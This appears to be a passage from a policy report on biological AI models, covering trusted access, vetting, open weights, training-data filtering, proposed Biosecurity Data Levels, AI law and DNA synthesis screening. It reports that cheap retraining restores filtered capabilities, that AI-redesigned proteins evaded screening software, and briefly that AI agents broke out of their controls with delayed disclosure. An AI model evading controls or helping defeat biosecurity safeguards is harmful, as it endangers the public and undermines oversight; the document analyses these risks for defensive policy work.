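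OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to another £200 million in kind. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing power and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. Each company sets the price of its own credits, so the contributions probably cost them less than their stated value. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and, in the government's words, "will look to provide trusted access" to its models. Basecamp Research, a British company, will contribute its biological models. Reid (2026) reports in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* that the government also set aside 65 million for developing countermeasures to pathogens. The article gives all its sums in euros, although the announcement was in pounds.

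### Scientists without the right credentials

The usual evidence of legitimacy favours people at large, established institutions. A scientist at a new institute in a poor country may have no institutional email address, few publications and no biosafety office, yet still do valuable work on a local disease. Carter and Butchello acknowledge this bias, particularly against researchers in the Global South, and the experts they interviewed raised it repeatedly.

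OpenAI's current rules show how gaps in access can arise unintentionally. Its plan for academic laboratories, which includes free seats, is open only to universities in the United States. A university elsewhere has to apply as a business customer or, if its work is defensive, to Rosalind Biodefense. The academic plan also excludes API access, so laboratories on it cannot connect the model to their own software.

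One reply is that hosted access can make science fairer than open downloads do. Running a large biological model takes expertise and expensive computers, which poorer laboratories often lack. An API supplies both, and Carter and Butchello would let anyone use level 2 models this way. This argument is persuasive for models of modest risk if the service is free or cheap. At higher levels, scientists at these laboratories would still have to pass the identity and affiliation checks.

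Hosts can accept other kinds of evidence. NTI's framework allows membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation in place of publications, and one interviewee wanted a person, not an automated system, to judge unusual applications. Participants in a workshop that CEPI and the World Health Organization's African office held in Nairobi in March 2026 said that decisions about whom to trust should consider local context. They also wanted the bodies overseeing these decisions to be representative and transparent. These measures would cost more than automatically checking email addresses, but they would exclude fewer of the people who may see the next outbreak first.

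Some scientists may decline to apply. One of NTI's interviewees said that researchers might not want to identify themselves for fear that their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Flexible criteria do not solve this, because these scientists worry about who will see their information.

### Companies as gatekeepers

Trusted-access programmes also give a few companies power over who can do certain kinds of science. Under its terms for biology research, OpenAI can suspend or end a customer's access "in its sole discretion" and without a refund. It can change the terms by posting an update, and the customer must cover third-party claims arising from use that breaches them. To contest a decision on GPT-Rosalind, an organisation must follow the instructions in the decision notice or contact OpenAI's own support staff.

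The companies also have commercial interests in the field. Anthropic bought the biotechnology company Coefficient Bio for $400 million, according to *Five Things*. A firm that develops medicines while deciding which competitors may use its best model has a conflict of interest, even if it never acts on it. Governments can also cut off access. Claude Mythos 5 became subject to export controls, and after US government approval Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations. A foreign laboratory that relied on the model would have had no say in this.

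In Britain the same companies will supply the AI Biosecurity Lab and submit their models to the government's AI Security Institute for testing. Because the lab is independent of government departments, the testers have some protection from pressure. Still, the government may find it harder to criticise these companies if it relies on the access they donate.

Only companies can switch their models' safeguards on and off, but others can decide which scientists get access. Researchers have long used human genetic data under rules that separate deciding on access from providing it. UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data from volunteers, publishes its access procedures, and a committee oversees applications to make sure that users are "bona fide researchers". GISAID, a database of virus genomes, asks for an institutional email address and acceptance of its terms. These precedents show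 that scientists will accept checks when they know the criteria and value what they get.

Rules on human genetic data are a less exact guide to security because they mainly protect the privacy of the people who gave the data, so a bad decision harms those people rather than starting an outbreak. A committee also approves the use of a fairly stable set of data, whereas an AI model can be used for new tasks that neither the applicant nor the committee foresaw. The independent committee with published criteria is the part worth copying, and an AI company could adopt it now, at least for appeals, without waiting for a law.

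### Vetted insiders

A person who passes every check can still misuse access. The US Justice Department concluded in 2010 that a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters of 2001, though he died before any trial. He would have met all the criteria in NTI's framework. The users in Anthropic's misuse cases were also working scientists, and some were backed by state institutions.

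OpenAI tries to make the customer's institution share the work of catching insiders who misuse their access. Applicants to its biology programme confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person responsible for insider threats. These measures help against an employee acting alone but do much less against an institution that supports the misuse, because OpenAI relies largely on the customer's own account of what happens inside.

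Imperfect vetting can still be worthwhile, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a million people use a model's restricted version and one in a million is malicious, so there is one attacker. A trusted-access programme has 10,000 members, and vetting cuts the malicious share to one in ten million, but the unlocked model gives an attacker 20 times as much help. The programme then adds only 2% to the total risk (10,000 × 0.0000001 × 20 = 0.02). If vetting screened out nobody, it would add 20%. The added risk also grows with membership, so a company that admits many more scientists, which would be fairer, also needs better monitoring.

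### Research that fits no category

Vetting works best when applicants can describe their work in advance. OpenAI's terms limit customers to the uses in their approved application, and NTI's strictest level requires a specific project. But research often changes direction after a surprising result, and a scientist might then have to stop and apply again.

Classifying the models is also difficult. Under NTI's examples, a tool that redesigns a gene-therapy virus would be at level 3, although the tool has a medical purpose and probably would not work on other viruses. A much broader genome model would be at level 2 because nobody has tested its designs. Careful developers could easily disagree about either classification. Carter and Butchello accept that there is no established method for assigning levels, and describe their guidance as a starting point.

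They suggest that hosts should, whenever possible, treat peer review, reproducing a result and improving a model as legitimate reasons for access. This would help with unusual work, because an independent scientist could check a restricted model without a project of their own. It would not help much with publication. One group at a US national laboratory told them that restricting its epidemiological model had left very few journals where it could publish, because most require authors to make their models openly available.

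## Open model weights and open pathogen data

Managed access requires a host who can turn users away. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no one can do this, because anyone can run the model on their own computers. Publishing a model's training data can also weaken managed access, since others can use it to train a new model. Scientists have good reasons to share both, so the dispute is over which weights and which data are dangerous enough to hold back.

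### What a developer gives up

Publishing weights has the same effect on safeguards as theft. The developer can no longer filter requests, monitor accounts or close them, and it can't recall the copies if someone discovers a new danger.

Refusals trained into an open model are easy to remove. Gaps that training leaves in its knowledge can last longer, because anyone filling them has to find the missing information and train the model on it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) calls the freedom to modify open models the defining challenge for their safety.

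SecureBio warns that open models also weaken the safeguards on closed ones. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open models were six to twelve months behind closed models, and Marshall and colleagues cite a May 2026 Epoch AI estimate of only four months. These estimates are for general ability, and the gap in biology may differ. If it is similar, restricting a frontier model delays access to comparable capabilities by a few months, unless the developers of open models add their own safeguards.

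Developers can also choose something between full release and none. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for tiered release because open weights drive research and widen access, but nobody can contain them afterwards. Biological models are often partly open. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. About 23% have open weights, 58% have open code for running the model, and 46% have open training data. Only 3.8% are available solely through an API. The field is more open than the share with open weights suggests, because many of these models are small enough for another laboratory to train again if it has the training code and data.

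### Where the misuse figures come from

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports in one paragraph that 23% of the best biological AI tools have high misuse potential, that 61.5% of those are fully open, and that only 3% of 375 tools have any safeguard. These figures are often cited together in debates about open biological models, but they come from two separate studies that examined different sets of tools.

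The first two come from the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe produced in 2025. The researchers found 1,131 tools in eight categories, narrowed them down to 57, and scored those on their misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index*). According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, 13 of the 57 (23%) were rated "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 were rated "Amber", meaning they needed case-by-case follow-up.

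The widely quoted 61.5% seems to represent just eight of the 13 Red tools. If two of those eight had been closed, it would have been 46%. Availability also counted towards a tool's score, so it is less surprising that many of the top-rated tools were open. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that 82.5% of the 57 tools had at least one open-source component. That is a looser test than being fully open, so the two percentages do not show that dangerous tools are less open than others.

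The 3% figure appears to come from Epoch AI. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) reported that fewer than 3% of more than 360 biological models had any safeguards, counting data filtering, risk evaluations, refusals and access controls. The most capable models tended to have more safeguards. In its later, larger database, Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 3.2% of all models, but for only 1.4% excluding frontier language models.

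| Figure | What the researchers counted | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| **23% have high misuse potential** | 13 of 57 state-of-the-art tools | The 57 do not represent biological tools in general |
| **61.5% of those are fully open** | Apparently 8 of the 13 | Very few tools, and availability helped determine the rating |
| **3% have any safeguard** | About 11 of 375 models | Includes many models that pose little risk |

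The 3% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because nearly half of the models in Epoch AI's newer database design proteins or small molecules, and many of those have no obvious connection to a pandemic. The share of Red tools with safeguards would be more informative, but these percentages are not enough to calculate it. Outsiders also can't easily check the ratings. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not disclose which finalist tools it assessed. The secrecy is understandable, since a public list of the most dangerous open tools would help an attacker.

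The figures do support the more modest claim that some of the most capable biological tools worry specialists, several of these are open, and safeguards are rare outside frontier language models. RAND is building an observatory to keep the ratings up to date, with summaries for the public and details for trusted governments. It also plans a calculator for developers to estimate the risk of their own tools.

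### Leaving dangerous data out of training

Developers who want to publish weights can leave the most worrying data out of training, but few developers of biological models do this. Epoch AI's percentages imply that about 17 models other than frontier language models had safeguards, and that about six of those were trained on filtered data.

Two of the six are well known. The Arc Institute trained its genome model Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The exclusion did not cover bacteriophages, so scientists could still use the Evo models to design them. EvolutionaryScale left a large set of viral proteins out of the open version of its protein model, ESM3. Both models did poorly on tasks involving the excluded kinds of virus, but ESM3 lost little of its ability on other proteins.

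The most thorough test of such exclusions comes from *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at UK AISI, Oxford and SecureBio. They trained protein models from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on a full protein database and others on filtered versions of it. They then compared models of the same size on three tasks: filling in hidden parts of a protein sequence, predicting the effects of mutations, and predicting which parts of a folded protein touch.

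Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The gap on viral proteins widened with model size because models trained on the full data improved faster as they got bigger. In predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, a model trained without them gained only 36% as much from scaling up as a full-data model did (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), compared with 99% as much for other proteins.

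A narrow filter achieved much of this. Removing only the proteins of human-infecting viruses took out 0.11% of the database. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives took out 4.8%, about 42 times as many entries. In models with 650 million parameters, however, the broader filter's reduction in performance at filling in viral sequences was only about 1.6 times as large.

Later training on the missing data restored almost all of the models' lost performance, and the computing cost was less than $100 even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But even a hundredfold increase would leave it under $10,000, which many laboratories could afford.

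These results are limited because the researchers trained each model only once, used a single model design, and measured skill with viral proteins rather than ability to cause harm. They also left out the cost of finding and preparing the missing data. That omission matters little for protein models at present, because most of the relevant data is public.

Studies of other models have had broadly similar results. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that further training quickly restored some of the capability that Evo 2's developers had tried to exclude, though the benefit carried over less easily between more distantly related viruses.

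Filtering has looked more durable in language models. O'Brien and colleagues removed text on dual-use biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. This added less than 1% to the computing needed for training and did not reduce the models' general abilities. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much hostile retraining as models protected by methods applied after training. Filtering protects less when a model can get dangerous information from a user or a search tool, because the filtered models could still use what they were given.

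The protection from filtering is also only relatively durable. Maiwald and colleagues calculate that reversing it would cost less than $100 too, for someone with a suitable dataset and the skill to use it. Filtering also does not always produce a clear gap. OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss on less biology data, but *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that this "did not lead to easy wins".

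A newer method might avoid some of the loss to honest scientists. During training, the developer confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model and can then remove that part. One training run would produce a complete version for vetted users and a reduced version for everyone else. If the developer published the reduced version's weights, others could still retrain it.

Since computing is cheap, the main obstacles to restoring a model's missing ability are skill and data. AI agents may reduce the need for skill. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents could help users rebuild abilities that developers have filtered out or restricted. Data would then be the main remaining obstacle, and some researchers have proposed controlling it before AI developers get it.

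### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

The best-known version of this proposal, "Biological data governance in an age of AI", appeared in *Science* on 5 February 2026. According to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by an academic at the University of Virginia, the article focuses narrowly on new data about viruses and cites health databases as evidence that scientists can work with tiered access. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes the scheme in more detail.

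The Biosecurity Data Level (BDL) framework is based on the premise that a biological model's capabilities depend heavily on its training data. Epoch AI likewise finds that data availability and quality seem to limit progress in biological AI more than computing power does. Each BDL therefore covers data that could add more to dangerous capabilities than data at the level below. The name is modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the numbers do not correspond.

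The higher levels mostly contain functional data, which records both a virus's genetic sequence and what the virus does, such as which animals it can infect or how well it spreads.

| Level | Data covered | Who gets access | Main technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **BDL-0** | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
| **BDL-1** | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users under managed access | Usage logs, download limits, alerts for unusual activity |
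| **BDL-2** | Data on traits such as host range, environmental stability and evasion of detection, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Users with an accredited identity | The same, plus hardware keys and watermarks |
| **BDL-3** | Data on spread, severity, immune evasion and resistance to treatment, in virus families likely to infect humans | Users with approval for a specific use | The same, plus a secure environment for the data |
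| **BDL-4** | Data on variants that spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural forms, in families likely to cause human pandemics | Users who have passed advance screening | The same, plus facial recognition and records of the data's origin |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to the data instead of downloading it, and staff or software would check the results before release. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way, through a platform called OpenSAFELY. Training large AI models would need far more computing power than such platforms usually offer. If a model learned from highly hazardous data, its weights would also have to stay in the research environment.

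Some of the other controls are not ready. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that a watermark may not survive editing of the data, that systems for spotting unusual activity lack good records of normal activity, and that hiding data from everyone while it is in use may be impossible. Monitoring how people type and recognising their faces would also intrude on scientists' privacy.

In the United States, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write the classification rules and revise them regularly. A scientist would classify a project before collecting any data, and an institutional or regional committee would review that decision by a guaranteed deadline. The board would handle the most worrying experiments itself, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would bind private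 companies as well as laboratories with government grants.

The deadlines and appeals respond to problems with existing controls. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues also want someone other than the main funder of research to enforce the rules, because a funder may not be objective about the work it pays for.

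The proposal has less formal support than some accounts suggest. Bloomfield and colleagues report that more than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the original Asilomar meeting. Those researchers supported the general idea, not the five levels. Their conference was separate from the April 2026 conference that led to the Asilomar Principles.

### Sorting three datasets

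Suppose a university has three new datasets. The first contains the genomes of bacteria from farm soil. It belongs in BDL-0, so the university can publish it as usual.

The second dataset contains the genetic sequences of viruses found in wild bats, but no laboratory measurements. These viruses infect eukaryotes, so the dataset belongs in BDL-1. Other scientists could still download it after a check, but the host would log their use and limit how much they could download at once.

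The third dataset records how mutations change the ability to evade immunity in a virus from a family that could cause a human pandemic. The data would be very useful to vaccine designers. The dataset belongs at least in BDL-3, and in BDL-4 if some variants evade immunity better than known natural forms. Users would have to work inside the secure environment and might be unable to take away a model they trained there. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions if the virus begins to cause a significant outbreak.

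Scientists are supposed to choose a level before collecting data, but in a case like the third dataset, they may only learn from the results that a variant is more dangerous. The rules would need either a second classification afterwards or a cautious one at the start, which would put some harmless data in the strictest tier.

### The case for openness

Scientists need to be able to check each other's work. If a team publishes a prediction without the model or data behind it, others may not be able to reproduce the result or find errors in it. Safety research depends on openness too. Wei and colleagues could test Evo 2's safeguards because its weights were public, and Maiwald and colleagues could train their own models because the developers of ESM-2, an open protein model, had documented their method. Outsiders can run such tests on a fully closed model only with the developer's permission.

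Open models also save other scientists from having to train a model from scratch. Epoch AI found that 253 of the 1,196 models in its database were adapted from an earlier one, including 58 from ESM-2. A laboratory that cannot afford to train a large model can adapt an open one to a local disease or crop without asking a company or a foreign committee for permission.

Restrictions would burden small laboratories the most, since few can host a model for years. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* adds that academic promotion committees reward open code and weights and would mostly not see a restricted release as an achievement. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for building a secure platform, but user fees could cover its running costs. A laboratory in a poor country would then have to pay to use data that is free today, some of which it might have supplied.

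Delay can cost lives during an outbreak, and the proposed exemption, though helpful, may come too late. Scientists need models and experience with a family of viruses before one of those viruses causes an epidemic, and the first weeks of an outbreak may pass before anyone recognises its significance. GISAID, the database of virus genomes, has supplied training data for 38 of the models Epoch AI counted, which shows how much pathogen research already relies on shared sequences.

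It may also be too late for restrictions to achieve much, because attackers can use the viral data that is already public, and nobody can recall it. Controls on new data would then burden honest scientists every day to deny attackers an advantage that nobody has measured. Existing tests measure how well a model predicts the properties of viral proteins, but not how much a better prediction would raise the chance of a pandemic.

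These are strong arguments against broad restrictions. Maiwald and colleagues found that even removing every viral protein gave only weak protection once someone had the missing data. Withdrawing the existing public databases would therefore probably fail, because copies are already widespread, and it would greatly damage research.

### Whether the dangerous data can be separated

Bloomfield and colleagues accept much of this case. They would leave most biological data open and restrict only newly created data. They also argue that data controls could make it safer to publish models, because attackers would be unable to get the functional data they need to retrain them. Developers would then have less reason to withhold model weights.

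The argument works only if dangerous abilities depend on a small, recognisable set of data. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* explains that biological sequences share common ancestry, so a model might learn about a restricted virus from distant organisms, in which case restricting viral data would achieve little.

When Maiwald and colleagues removed some viruses from the training data of protein models, the models got worse mostly on the excluded families. The models had to learn about a family from its own data, which suggests that controls on one family could work without harming research on others. But when the models predicted the effects of mutations, the researchers could be confident of a loss in only one family, and in some others there was almost none. A rule that treated all families alike would restrict some data for no clear benefit.

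These experiments also tested the removal of sequences, which fall mainly in BDL-1, rather than the kind of data in the top levels. Most existing sequences are already public. BDL-3 and BDL-4 rest on the assumption that functional data adds much more than sequences do. This is plausible because cells and bodies are so complex that a genome alone may not reveal how well a virus spreads. But Bloomfield and colleagues admit that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If sequences turn out to be enough, controls on new functional data would protect much less than expected, and they say they would have to revise the scheme.

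The wording of the levels also needs work. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise US research rules for asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipated", because that leaves room for subjective judgement, but their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 use the same phrase. They expect the board to replace it with specific virus families, data types and quantities. Specifying these is the hardest part of the job, and two careful experts could disagree about which families are "likely" to cause a pandemic.

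The scheme also covers only viruses. Data on a contagious bacterium or a crop fungus would fall into BDL-0 however dangerous the data was, and functional data on plant viruses does not clearly fit any level above BDL-1. This keeps the scheme small but leaves out some agricultural harms that count as pandemic-level.

Controlling a narrow band of data therefore looks possible for some viruses, but nobody has yet shown which data it should include. The best candidates for early controls are large new sets of functional data on variants with enhanced pandemic traits, because few scientists need them and a mistake could do great harm. The case for BDL-1 is much weaker because it would put checks on a large amount of ordinary virus research while most data of the same kind remained freely available elsewhere.

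Researchers could test the assumption about functional data as Maiwald and colleagues tested sequences, by training matching models with and without that data and comparing them on safe proxy tasks. A board could then set its levels on better grounds than expert opinion alone.

### Rules in one country

A national rule would not stop a laboratory abroad from publishing the same kind of data, and anyone could then download it. Zakaria reports that the 57 finalist tools in the Global Risk Index came from 24 countries. Bloomfield and colleagues say their framework can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

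One country's rules might still be useful for a while, because functional datasets are less interchangeable than models. If several companies have equally capable models and one publishes its weights, the restrictions on the others lose most of their value. Each dataset, however, may cover a different virus or trait, and producing it takes money, equipment and skilled staff. If a country produced 40% of the most sensitive new data and restricted access to all of it, attackers could not get that data until someone elsewhere repeated the work. How much this reduced the danger would depend on whether the remaining 60% was enough to train a useful model.

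Controlling data in only some countries would also have drawbacks. Among the biological models for which Epoch AI has data on organisations, about 29% involved organisations from more than one country. A team split between a country with controls and one without might have to keep part of its data in a secure environment that some members could not use. Scientists might also move sensitive projects to countries with looser rules, where the data would remain open and the work would be less supervised.

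Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that, if Congress acts slowly, the NIH issue the first version of the rules itself, as it did for genetic engineering in the 1970s. Such rules usually bind only institutions that accept NIH grants. A university might then have to restrict access to a dataset that a privately funded laboratory could put online.

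## Voluntary commitments, law and DNA synthesis screening

A rule tied to research grants doesn't cover the developers of frontier AI models, because they don't need the grants. Since 2023 these companies have worked mainly under safety policies they wrote themselves. Some researchers were already arguing in 2024 that governments should require more.

### The 2024 argument for mandatory evaluation

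In August 2024, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues proposed in *AI and biosecurity* that governments require an independent evaluation of the most advanced biological AI models before release. Two of them had signed the protein designers' pledge of March 2024 as supporters, but the group still expected voluntary testing to fall short because academics face pressure to publish quickly, model developers often lack expertise in biosecurity, and there was no standard way to assess the risk.

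Under the proposal, a US federal agency would have the power to evaluate these models and impose safety measures. Officials and outside experts would keep a set of tests up to date and decide in advance which results should cause concern. One safe proxy test might have an AI-run laboratory try to make a benign organism, with the threshold set as the percentage of steps it completes without help. The agency could then restrict access to a model or require its developer to offer it only through an API, but it would presume by default that models should be open.

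The rules would cover private companies as well as grant holders. US drug regulation is a precedent, since companies seeking approval for a drug must meet ethical standards in their human trials regardless of who paid for the trials.

The agency would examine only models that exceeded a compute limit or were trained on especially sensitive data. Bloomfield and colleagues gave 10²⁶ operations as an example of the limit, a thousand times the 2023 reporting threshold for biological models. Few if any biological models would have reached it, so most of the models examined would have qualified because of their training data. Bloomfield and colleagues also found that, of 59 publications on biological models, 58% had an author in the United States, as did 18 of the 20 models trained with the most computing power. An American law alone would therefore have covered most of the largest models of the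 time.

One objection was that the risk was too poorly understood to regulate. Bloomfield and colleagues conceded that genome models could produce only a blurry approximation of a bacterial genome, that their designs needed laboratory testing, and that they might not yet have been able to contribute much to a pandemic. The sceptical review by Peppin and colleagues also found no immediate danger. A law based on so little evidence could have locked in the wrong tests for years.

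The reply was that a regulator who waited for proof of danger would act too late, because the ingredients of a dangerous model already existed or soon would. Scientists could produce ever more pathogen data at falling cost. The genome model Evo also showed how little time there might be to react. Within weeks of its release, other scientists had retrained it on a harmless family of human-infecting viruses, a kind of data its developers had left out.

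The objection is strong against a law that bans any model above a certain score, since nobody could have said in 2024 which score was dangerous. It is much weaker against a law that requires testing, because regulators would learn about the risk from the tests, and only a small number of models would have faced some delay. But such a law would have needed an agency with enough money and expertise to test quickly.

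### Voluntary commitments in practice

In its original safety policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It removed that pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops and its rivals don't, the same capability may soon reach the public from a developer with weaker safeguards. But this is also one of the best arguments for a law, because a rule that binds every developer reduces the competitive disadvantage of stopping. A pledge that depends on having a lead will fail when competition is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

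Companies have kept other promises. Anthropic applied its stronger biology safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before it was sure the model needed them, and chose to publish its five biological misuse cases. The pledge to pause was a last resort, and dropping it did not remove the filters and access controls. The record suggests that companies will voluntarily adopt safeguards that are not too burdensome, but gives little reason to expect them to give up a release that a rival would make anyway.

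Voluntary disclosure has also been slow. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, OpenAI and other companies often took weeks or months to disclose a series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of their controls, in some cases disclosing them only after independent researchers had found out. These incidents concerned hacking, but the same companies would decide how quickly to report a biological incident.

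Officials have also had to improvise. According to SecureBio, Anthropic's Claude Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in the software behind power grids, banks and hospitals. In 2026, Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access to the model so that they could repair their systems. SecureBio calls this an ad hoc success because it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly.

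Two months later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, and officials feared that users could get around its safeguards and use the same abilities. The US Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic withdrew it worldwide in response. The department later lifted its restrictions but kept the right to reimpose them.

The dispute was about cyberattacks, and SecureBio expects a similar surprise in biology to be harder to handle. An AI model can find and exploit a software flaw entirely on a computer, whereas biological harm also requires materials and laboratory work. Uplift in biology is therefore likely to grow gradually, with no single result that settles whether a model is dangerous, and a regulator with 90 minutes cannot run a laboratory trial.

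### What binds developers in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act is the most demanding of the laws considered here. It has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must test these models, including by trying to defeat their safeguards. They must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

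A code of practice from July 2025 gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They propose in advance how much risk they will accept, which the Commission's AI Office can challenge, and send the office a report on each model. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it. A model that only predicts protein structures is probably outside these rules because it isn't general-purpose.

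California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework and explain how they assess catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with a biological weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

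California's law makes voluntary policies partly enforceable, because the state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. But a company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law therefore did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its pledge the following month. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

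Keith (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that there is still no comprehensive federal law on AI. A 1989 federal statute punishes making biological weapons with up to life in prison, and Congress made prosecution easier after the anthrax letters of 2001. Neither measure requires AI developers to test their models.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to submit frontier models for testing before release, but taking part is voluntary. On 29 September he and the heads of several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes the accord as non-binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". The accord supports independent auditors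 and safeguards against cyber, biological and chemical threats.

| Measure | Binding on AI developers? | What it asks on biological risk | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Yes | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports for models with systemic risk | In force, with fines |
| **EU code of practice** | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | Assessment of weapons risks; report on each model | In use |
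| **California's frontier AI law** | Yes | Published framework, risk assessments and incident reports | In force |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | Yes, from January | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| **US executive order of June 2026** | No | Testing before release | In effect, voluntary |
| **White House accord** | No | Internal controls and independent auditors | Signed in September |
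| **FRONTIER Act** | Not yet | Risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | A bill in the House |

No measure in force requires government approval before a model is released, the power Bloomfield and colleagues wanted an agency to have. The United States has a body that could test models, but the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes it as leaderless and small. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its findings on AI models. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, an arrangement that critics fear could expose its findings to political pressure.

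Congress may limit state laws as well as change the federal position. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its original text would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, proposed in November to let stricter state laws remain in force.

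The Trump administration has also tried to override state laws, but so far only through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, but it was unclear what the new majority would do about either.

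### How synthesis screening works

The US government has gone further in regulating the sale of synthetic DNA. Many laboratories order DNA online, and a company makes the sequence and ships it. Others have a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA on site. Screening adds checks before anyone gets the material:

1. The seller verifies who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for synthetic DNA.
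2. Software compares short, overlapping stretches of the order with a database of "sequences of concern", meaning sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
3. If there is a match, the seller works out whether it matters. Harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones, so some matches pose no known risk.
4. If the concern remains, the seller asks what the DNA is for and who will use it. The customer may have to show that their institution has approved the work.
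5. The seller fills the order or refuses it, and reports suspicious cases to the authorities.
6. The seller keeps a record, which investigators could use later.

Checking shorter stretches of DNA lets the software detect smaller pieces of a dangerous sequence, but it also produces more accidental matches for staff to check. A 2024 US framework initially set the length at 200 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, and was due to reduce it to 50 in October 2026. According to Rutgers University's guidance to its researchers, sellers also had to declare publicly that they followed the framework and keep records for at least three years.

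Screening software needs regular updates because AI can produce sequences unlike those in its database. In October 2025, researchers reported that some AI-redesigned proteins could escape detection in computer tests. They did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and the screening companies had released fixes before the study appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

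Sellers that screen are also at a commercial disadvantage. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026), a commentary on a paper by Jacob Beal and Tessa Alexanian, points out that competitors can skip the checks and offer lower prices and faster service. Some sellers therefore want a law that would impose the cost of screening on all sellers.

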